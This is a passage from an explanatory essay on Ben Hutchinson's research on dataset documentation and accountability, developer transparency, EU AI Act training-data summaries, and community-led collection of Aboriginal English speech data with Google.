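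Two years later, the city allows electric scooters on its pavements, and the maintainer has to decide whether the photos still meet the requirements. The maintenance plan also covers who pays for this work and how residents can have a photo removed. The company can't guarantee removal once it has given copies to others, so Hutchinson and colleagues recommend tight limits on sharing data that people may want to contest. They also note that it is easier to find money to create infrastructure than to maintain it. A team that can neither fund the upkeep nor accept the risks of neglect should not make the dataset.

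Pass-or-fail tests work well for counts like the 640 photos, but less well for a requirement such as "representative of the city's pedestrians". Hutchinson and colleagues suggest that a test that is hard to write may be a sign of an unclear requirement. Sometimes it is, but residents and engineers may also understand "representative" and still disagree about who should be in the photos.

### Who answers for bad data

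In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to holding anyone accountable for a computer system. Hutchinson and colleagues apply three of them to datasets.

One obstacle to accountability is the problem of many hands. If a bus system fails to detect wheelchair users, the bus company, the camera supplier and the labelling firm can each blame the others. The proposed remedy is to divide the work into stages, give each stage a named owner and keep records that every team can use.

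Another barrier is artifacts, or unintended flaws, such as the link between children and school crossings. The remedy is to consult a wide range of people, write down what the dataset is supposed to contain and treat it as "guilty until proven innocent", which includes adversarial testing.

Nissenbaum also observed that people use the computer as a scapegoat, and Hutchinson and colleagues think that people now use data the same way. A company may blame biased data as if nobody had chosen it. Hutchinson and colleagues would require the company to show how the dataset was created and justify its choices, especially if the data came from an application's logs or another model's output.

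Naming an owner for each document makes it easier to find who made a decision, but the owner can be blamed for someone else's choice. For example, the data scientist's name is on the testing report even if a manager refused to pay for more photos. The template for the requirements specification has a grid for people to sign, which helps if those who control the budget have to sign it. Owning a document is different from owning the data, and the question of who owns data became central to Hutchinson's later project on Aboriginal English.

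The paper leaves out Nissenbaum's fourth barrier, which concerns legal liability. This fits the limits Hutchinson and colleagues set themselves. Following earlier work, they divide accountability into three phases. First, people provide information about what they did. Then a forum, meaning those they must answer to, discusses that information and can ask for more. Finally, the forum imposes consequences.

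The five documents serve only the information phase, and the paper calls such records "necessary (but not sufficient)". It suggests audits, focus groups and public hearings for the discussion phase, but has little on consequences. The templates don't require anyone to publish the documents. They seem to have been written with Google in mind, since one includes a question about whether other teams "within Google" should get the data. If only the bus company's staff read the testing report, residents are no better able to object than before.

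Outside researchers found faults in ImageNet by looking at its pictures and labels, without a requirements specification, so it is a little too strong to call records necessary for accountability. But records are hard to replace when someone wants to know who made a choice and what the alternatives were.

### Cost, credit and text from the web

Producing five documents, with owners, reviewers and testers, takes a lot of time, and the paper does not estimate how much. Hutchinson and colleagues say the costs and benefits need more study. They expect the largest savings in maintenance, when the people who made the dataset have left or forgotten what they did. This is plausible for a company that will use its data for ten years. A student who needs a dataset for one paper would have to do most of the same work but would save little time later.

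Language models could make these records easier to write. *MetaGAI* (2026) is a benchmark for how well they generate model and data cards, and *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) deals with the same task. However, a language model can only work from what people have recorded. If nobody noted why the labellers outlined only the visible part of a pedestrian, any reason the model gives will be a guess.

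The lack of credit for data work is harder to fix because it depends on people outside the team. Hutchinson and colleagues ask universities to teach dataset development, conferences to reward it and employers to treat documentation as part of the job instead of an extra burden. These requests are sensible, but they go to the same institutions that undervalue the work now. Developers may get some reward from users for documenting their models. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analyzed about 32,000 model cards and found that they had a moderate effect on downloads. However, *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) found only a weak link between how complete a card was and how well the model performed, so a thorough card is poor evidence of a good model.

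The scheme fits text from the web least well. Developers of language models collect huge amounts of writing that other people produced for other reasons, often before anyone has written a requirement. The paper partly addresses this by suggesting that a team can write requirements later and test an existing dataset against them. When data arrives continuously, the paper treats the automated process that selects and cleans it as the "dataset" and says teams should test that process. A developer could therefore document which sites it used, which languages it kept and what its filters removed.

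Nobody can write an implementation diary for millions of strangers' web pages. A general-purpose model also has no fixed list of uses, so its requirements specification can never be complete. The developer will be tempted to write requirements that the text already meets. The five documents work much better for the photos of pedestrians and for the smaller, hand-labelled datasets that developers use to refine and test language models.

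### How much developers document

Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, a website where people share models. *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* (2025) found that over 31% of the models it examined had no card in March 2025, and that only 5.55% of its software-engineering models came with test results. Existing cards cover technical matters best. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) checked 100 cards and found that over 90% described the model's architecture, metrics and computing needs, but only about 60% described unsuitable uses.

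Information about data is scarcer. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of 159,000 models, of which 14% disclosed their training datasets and 18% reported anything about bias. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) covers 97,940 automatically generated records, in which model-card documentation had an average score of 19.51%, the lowest of five categories. The software that generated these records may have missed details that developers gave in ordinary prose. Many models on the site are also experiments with few users, for which a missing card does little harm.

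That excuse doesn't apply to the largest developers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their main models. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to just under 41, and training data was among the most opaque topics. Some of the fall may be due to new questions and newly added companies, but some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for instance, stopped disclosing its computing and energy use, which it had reported in 2024. IBM scored 95, which shows that a commercial developer can be open. Google, Hutchinson's employer, lost six points and was in a middle group that averaged 36.

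### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act has made some of this documentation compulsory. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training data. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the summary includes a list of the websites they took the most data from.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for these summaries in January 2026. They found four, plus a Microsoft document with a similar structure, and none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They graded all five on transparency and usefulness. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss model family, got an A and an A+, while Microsoft's document got a D and an F. Microsoft answered one question about training data by stating that it obeys the laws on personal information.

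The missing summaries were not all breaches, because models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The search also took place before 2 August 2026, when the EU gained enforcement powers, including fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Three weeks later, the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The law therefore provides a forum that can ask questions and impose consequences, the two phases that the five documents don't cover.

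Stricter rules will apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software that scores exams or sorts job applications. Annex IV of the Act, on the European Commission's website, calls for "datasheets" that describe the training data and its provenance, so the researchers' term now appears in law. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the main deadline for companies has been postponed by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and that other systems have until August 2028.

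For general-purpose models, the public summary covers much less than Hutchinson's five documents. It lists the data's sources and some of the developer's processing, such as removing illegal content. A reader can learn that a developer took text from a particular website, but not why the developer thought the text suitable, what tests it failed or who will correct it.

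## Collecting language data with the communities who speak it

The five dataset documents record who made each choice, but the people whose language a dataset contains may have had no say in those choices. Much of Hutchinson's recent work aims to give them a say, mainly in Australia. People there spoke more than 250 local languages before colonisation. Communities still use or are reviving just over 120, and more than 90% of those are endangered. Until the mid-20th century, government and mission schools forbade Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander children to speak their languages.

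### What experienced researchers recommend

*It's how you do things that matters* (Cooper, Heldreth and Hutchinson, 2024) reports hour-long interviews with 17 researchers who work on language technology in or with Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities. All 17 said a project must start with something the community needs, and that it takes a long relationship to find out what that is. Many warned against starting with a technology. Most said the communities they knew wanted language technology mainly to pass on their culture. Some pointed to languages like Aboriginal English and Kriol, a creole of northern Australia, which many people use at work, at school and in clinics.

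Cooper and colleagues recommend that researchers first ask a community about its goals, perhaps after demonstrating existing tools at a community event. Researchers should work through the community's representative bodies and negotiate who controls the project's resources and results, including Indigenous ownership or co-ownership of the data. Collecting the data should itself be useful to people, for instance by teaching them about the technology. The data should be kept in an archive that the community can use, because apps and websites are, in one interviewee's word, "disposable".

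Collecting data with communities is slow, and companies now train single models on hundreds of languages. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024), whose first two authors are Andrew Smart and Hutchinson, points out that such a company is unlikely to employ people who know most of those languages. Smart, Hutchinson and their co-authors blame the habit of treating language as data and overlooking its speakers. As a compromise, Cooper and colleagues suggest starting with one or two communities and building a template that others can adapt.

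The interviews show what experienced researchers think works. Most of the 17 interviewees were not Indigenous, none came from a Torres Strait Islander community, and the first ones interviewed were people the research team already knew of. Researchers who build language technology probably also think it is worth having. A community that turned a project away, or regretted accepting one, might give very different advice.

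### Sacred texts as training data

Many NLP researchers can get text in a language without meeting its speakers, by downloading a Bible translation. The Bible exists in over 2,000 languages, translators take great care over it, and its numbered verses make it easy to match sentences across languages. In his single-author paper *Modeling the Sacred*, Hutchinson (2024) argues that researchers have treated such texts as "just data".

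In August 2023 Hutchinson searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of NLP papers, for "bible" and got between 1,920 and 3,890 results (the site's counts vary between searches). He checked the first 100 results for "bible" and the first 100 for "koran". Of the 88 relevant Bible papers, 48% dealt with at least one Indigenous language. Of the 64 relevant Quran papers, 73% were about machine translation. None of the papers that tested translation systems discussed the ethics of doing so, though many Muslims find translation of the Quran problematic.

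Many of these translations exist because missionaries wanted converts, and some missions made schooling or health care conditional on conversion. The Kenyan human rights scholar Makau Mutua has argued that the effect on Indigenous cultures amounts to cultural genocide. Hutchinson thinks this seems right in some cases but may be too strong in others. The Anindilyakwa people of Groote Eylandt, for example, reinterpreted Christianity in their own way, and some communities have used Bible translations to help keep a language alive.

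Researchers should therefore ask where a text came from and who agreed to its use, which evaluations of the finished model usually ignore. For a religious text, they should ask whether the religion's followers consider the translators the right people for the work, whether the translators were paid fairly, and whether the people who read it aloud consented to the use of their voices. If they buy the text from a missionary organisation, they should also ask what it will do with the money. Hutchinson also suggests that consent may have to come from a community as well as from individuals.

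Researchers sometimes use text without even getting permission from the copyright holder. JW300 is a dataset of text in 300 languages from the website of the Jehovah's Witnesses. Masakhane, a grassroots African NLP project, trained translation models on it until 2023, when it received legal advice that this breached copyright. It then asked the Jehovah's Witnesses for permission, and they refused.

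Hutchinson wants researchers to discuss these questions in their papers, apply more than one ethical theory, study how religious text skews a model, state their own cultural position and attend to marginalised communities. In stating his own position, he says he is competent only in English and has no background in religious studies. He chose not to weigh the benefits of using these texts against the objections, so the paper doesn't settle the hardest case, a language in which the Bible is the only large text. Without it, the speakers may get no software at all, and only they can say whether they would prefer that to software that might translate "Cain fought with Abel" but not a conversation at a clinic.

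### Why speech recognition fails speakers of Aboriginal English

Hutchinson is now working directly with speakers on a project about Aboriginal English, which around 80% of Indigenous people in Australia speak. Its speakers may say "aks" for "ask", add or drop an *h*, or use a double subject, as in "my niece, she did it". Some words come from older languages. For example, "dardy" (good, or good-looking) comes from Nyungar, a language of southwest Western Australia. Some varieties are close to standard Australian English, while others are mostly unintelligible to people who speak only the standard.

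An ASR system learns from recordings paired with transcripts, and most of these come from mainstream speakers. If a word or pronunciation is rare in the recordings, the system tends to output a more common word that sounds similar.

In *‘We gotta act white’* (2025), Celeste Rodríguez Louro, a linguist who directs the Language Lab at the University of Western Australia, describes Indigenous-led interviews with speakers about voice technology. One woman asked a device to call her sister, and it started calling a former boss. Even at home, people switched to what they called their "customer service voice" to be understood. Some blamed themselves for the failures, and one wondered whether the cause was a low IQ. The article doesn't give the number of interviewees, so it doesn't show how common these failures are. Hutchinson found "serious misalignment" between speech and captions in YouTube videos,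 but he doesn't give an error rate either.

Rodríguez Louro thinks the pressure to switch creates stressful and exhausting labour. Glenys Collard, a Nyungar scholar and first-language speaker of Aboriginal English, directs the project with her. Collard thinks asking First Nations people to speak differently means asking them to suppress part of who they are. "I want to give my mob the choice, the option to use technology," she told the news agency AAP, as Dudley-Nicholson reported in *Google, researchers team to teach AI Aboriginal English*.

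### Pictures in place of yarning

In *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (2025), first author Hutchinson and co-authors Rodríguez Louro, Collard and Cooper explain how the project works. They wrote the paper for FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

The team started with YouTube, where it found 776 videos (111 hours) in which at least half the speech was Aboriginal English. Listeners counted a speaker only if they heard at least two features that distinguish the variety from standard Australian English. The team used the videos to draft transcription rules. It did not copy or republish the videos, but it did not contact the people who made them either, which is hard to reconcile with Hutchinson's questions about consent for religious recordings.

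For new recordings, Goorlil Consulting, an Indigenous-owned firm, designed pictures to prompt talk about everyday subjects, including food, fishing, sport and hanging out at the shops. The pictures took the place of yarning, an Indigenous form of storytelling and conversation that Collard and Rodríguez Louro had used for years. Yarning produces natural speech and avoids direct questions, which many Indigenous people find awkward or offensive. But in earlier sessions people had told stories of dispossession, trauma and suicide. The two researchers keep those recordings closed, and they did not want to collect such stories for Google.

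Paid Aboriginal fieldworkers lead the collection, and speakers can record in their own homes and be paid. The three fieldworkers named in the paper are all Nyungar. The project also covers the Pilbara, Queensland and Alice Springs, and the university planned to recruit and train assistants in different parts of the country.

An Indigenous team under Collard checks the recordings and transcripts and deletes unsafe material, such as stories about particular people or places, traditional knowledge and trauma. Dudley-Nicholson instead reports that the project's Indigenous advisory committee will vet the material before Google gets it. A committee could be more independent than the project's own staff.

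These precautions are sensible, but they may make the data less useful. Someone talking about a picture of fishing is unlikely to describe chest pain or a court date. Deleting stories about people and places also removes names, which a phone must recognise to call the right person. Google could get lists of names elsewhere, but it would have fewer examples of how these speakers pronounce them.

### Which spelling is correct?

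Developers usually judge speech recognition by its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words in the output divided by the number of words in a human transcript. This measure works badly for Aboriginal English, which has no standard spelling. "Gadigal" and "Cadigal" are both accepted names for the same people of the Sydney region, and some Indigenous people deliberately write "Blak" for "Black". Either difference in spelling would count as an error.

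Counting wrong letters doesn't solve the problem. Writing "Cadigal" for "Gadigal" gets one letter out of seven wrong, an error rate of 14%. Writing "Kukatj" for "Kukatja" has the same error rate, but these are two unrelated languages from places thousands of kilometres apart. This is a clear example of what Hutchinson had complained about in his work on evaluation, that accuracy scores treat all errors as equally bad.

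Hutchinson and colleagues plan to list the spellings that the community accepts and stop counting them as errors. They also plan to ask Aboriginal people how much an exact transcript matters to them. The answer may depend on the use, because spelling matters little in a voice search that only a computer will process, but the spelling "Blak" can be part of what the speaker means in a message to a cousin.

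### Does the design meet its own risks?

The paper lists eight opportunities. Four come from better software: easier dictation, more accurate transcripts of personal messages such as voicemail, better video captions, and voice assistants and call centres that understand the speaker. The other four come from the project itself, which could improve non-Indigenous people's understanding of Indigenous history, provide paid work, build skills and give Indigenous people more control over their data.

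It also lists nine risks. The last column of the table assesses the project's response to each.

| Risk | The project's response | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| The technology doesn't suit the community | Earlier research and expert partners | The later interviews suggest real demand |
| The recordings miss important variation | Several regions; Indigenous fieldworkers | Good on regions, but the prompts limit the topics |
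| Errors make speakers feel ashamed | Fewer errors | Unknown without results |
| Transcripts force people's speech into mainstream spellings | Community help with the transcription rules | Good, if Google's products keep those spellings |
| The project damages relationships | Partners whom the community already knows | Depends partly on how Google uses the data |
| The community has no real part | Collard's leadership; Indigenous staff and consultants | Strong in collecting data, weak in setting goals |
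| Collection is culturally unsafe | Picture prompts and screening | The strongest part of the design |
| The project ignores Indigenous rights over data | University ownership; an advisory committee | Partial |
| Indigenous experts get no credit | Co-authorship | Met for Collard in this paper |

The project's weak points all concern who has power over it. Hutchinson and colleagues acknowledge that Google set the project's goal and that the community did not drive it, whereas the researchers in the interview study wanted projects to start with a community's needs. The advisory committee meets quarterly and offers "critical feedback", but the paper doesn't mention a veto. Its two named members, Clint Bracknell and Sharon Davis, are Indigenous experts who also hold positions at the university. The University of Western Australia describes a steering committee with a First Nations majority that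 oversees the project, but it is unclear whether this is the same body. In 2024, Berman, Hutchinson and their co-authors had called for representative bodies that could hold developers to account, which is more power than an advisory committee has.

### Who owns the recordings, and who profits

The university owns the recordings and decides on licences. Google pays for the project, provides infrastructure for collecting the data, gets a commercial licence to the data and owns any speech recognition models it builds from them. This is a form of Indigenous data governance, in which Indigenous people help decide how others collect, keep and use data about them. University ownership differs, however, from the Indigenous ownership or co-ownership that Cooper and colleagues had recommended.

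One objection is that Google will profit from the speech of people whom colonisers once punished for speaking their own languages. Better speech recognition makes its phones, search and video captions more attractive. The speakers receive a payment, but the paper doesn't mention giving them a share of later revenue.

Collard's wish to give people a choice is a good reply. Speakers can benefit even if Google does too, and if the project stopped, they would still have to use their customer service voices. The team also expects to make the recordings open access, subject to the committee's advice, so other developers might benefit too.

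Open access would make control harder, though, because nobody can recall the copies. Owning the recordings also gives the university little control over the models, because a model that Google has already trained on them will still work if the university later restricts them. The university's control therefore depends largely on the terms of the licence, including how long it lasts and whether Google may use the voices for other purposes, such as artificial speech. Neither the paper nor Hutchinson's announcement gives these terms.

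The university's researchers negotiated a clause on Indigenous cultural and intellectual property in the research agreement of November 2023. Under the clause, the two sides will "work collaboratively" during the research to agree on how far Australian protocols should apply. This gives the researchers a basis for raising concerns but does not commit Google to any particular protocol.

More than forty Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people and allies proposed a stricter standard when they met at Macquarie University in January 2025, a month before Google announced the project. *Envisioning Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander AI Futures Communique* (Barrowcliffe, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) describes what they wanted by 2035. AI systems would use Indigenous data only with the relevant community's consent, for a stated purpose and a limited time, after which developers would have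 to ask again. Agreements involving cultural knowledge would ensure fair compensation. The participants acknowledged that some Indigenous people reject AI altogether, but also worried that staying out of AI would leave communities further behind.

Consent that expires would be hard to apply to speech recognition, because a developer might have to retrain its model whenever a community declined to renew. It would also be hard to combine with open access. Vidanaarachchi, Perera and colleagues (2026), in *AI must be built with Indigenous Knowledges, not against them*, want governments to make Indigenous rights over data legally binding, so that communities don't have to rely on a company's goodwill. The commercial objection is a good reason to demand better terms, such as a limited licence and a share of the revenue, but a weaker reason to abandon the project.

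Barrowcliffe and colleagues also name the risks of "agentive AI systems", meaning systems that act on their own, as a subject for further debate. They take no position on these risks, and because the document has 37 authors, it is weak evidence of what Hutchinson himself thinks about them.

Google aimed to add Aboriginal English to its services in mid-2026, according to Dudley-Nicholson, who warned that the work could take longer. By early December 2026 there was no public sign of a released dataset or recognition results. The University of Western Australia's project page still describes datasets the partnership "will build", but it also lists a December 2025 seminar as upcoming, so it may be a year out of date.
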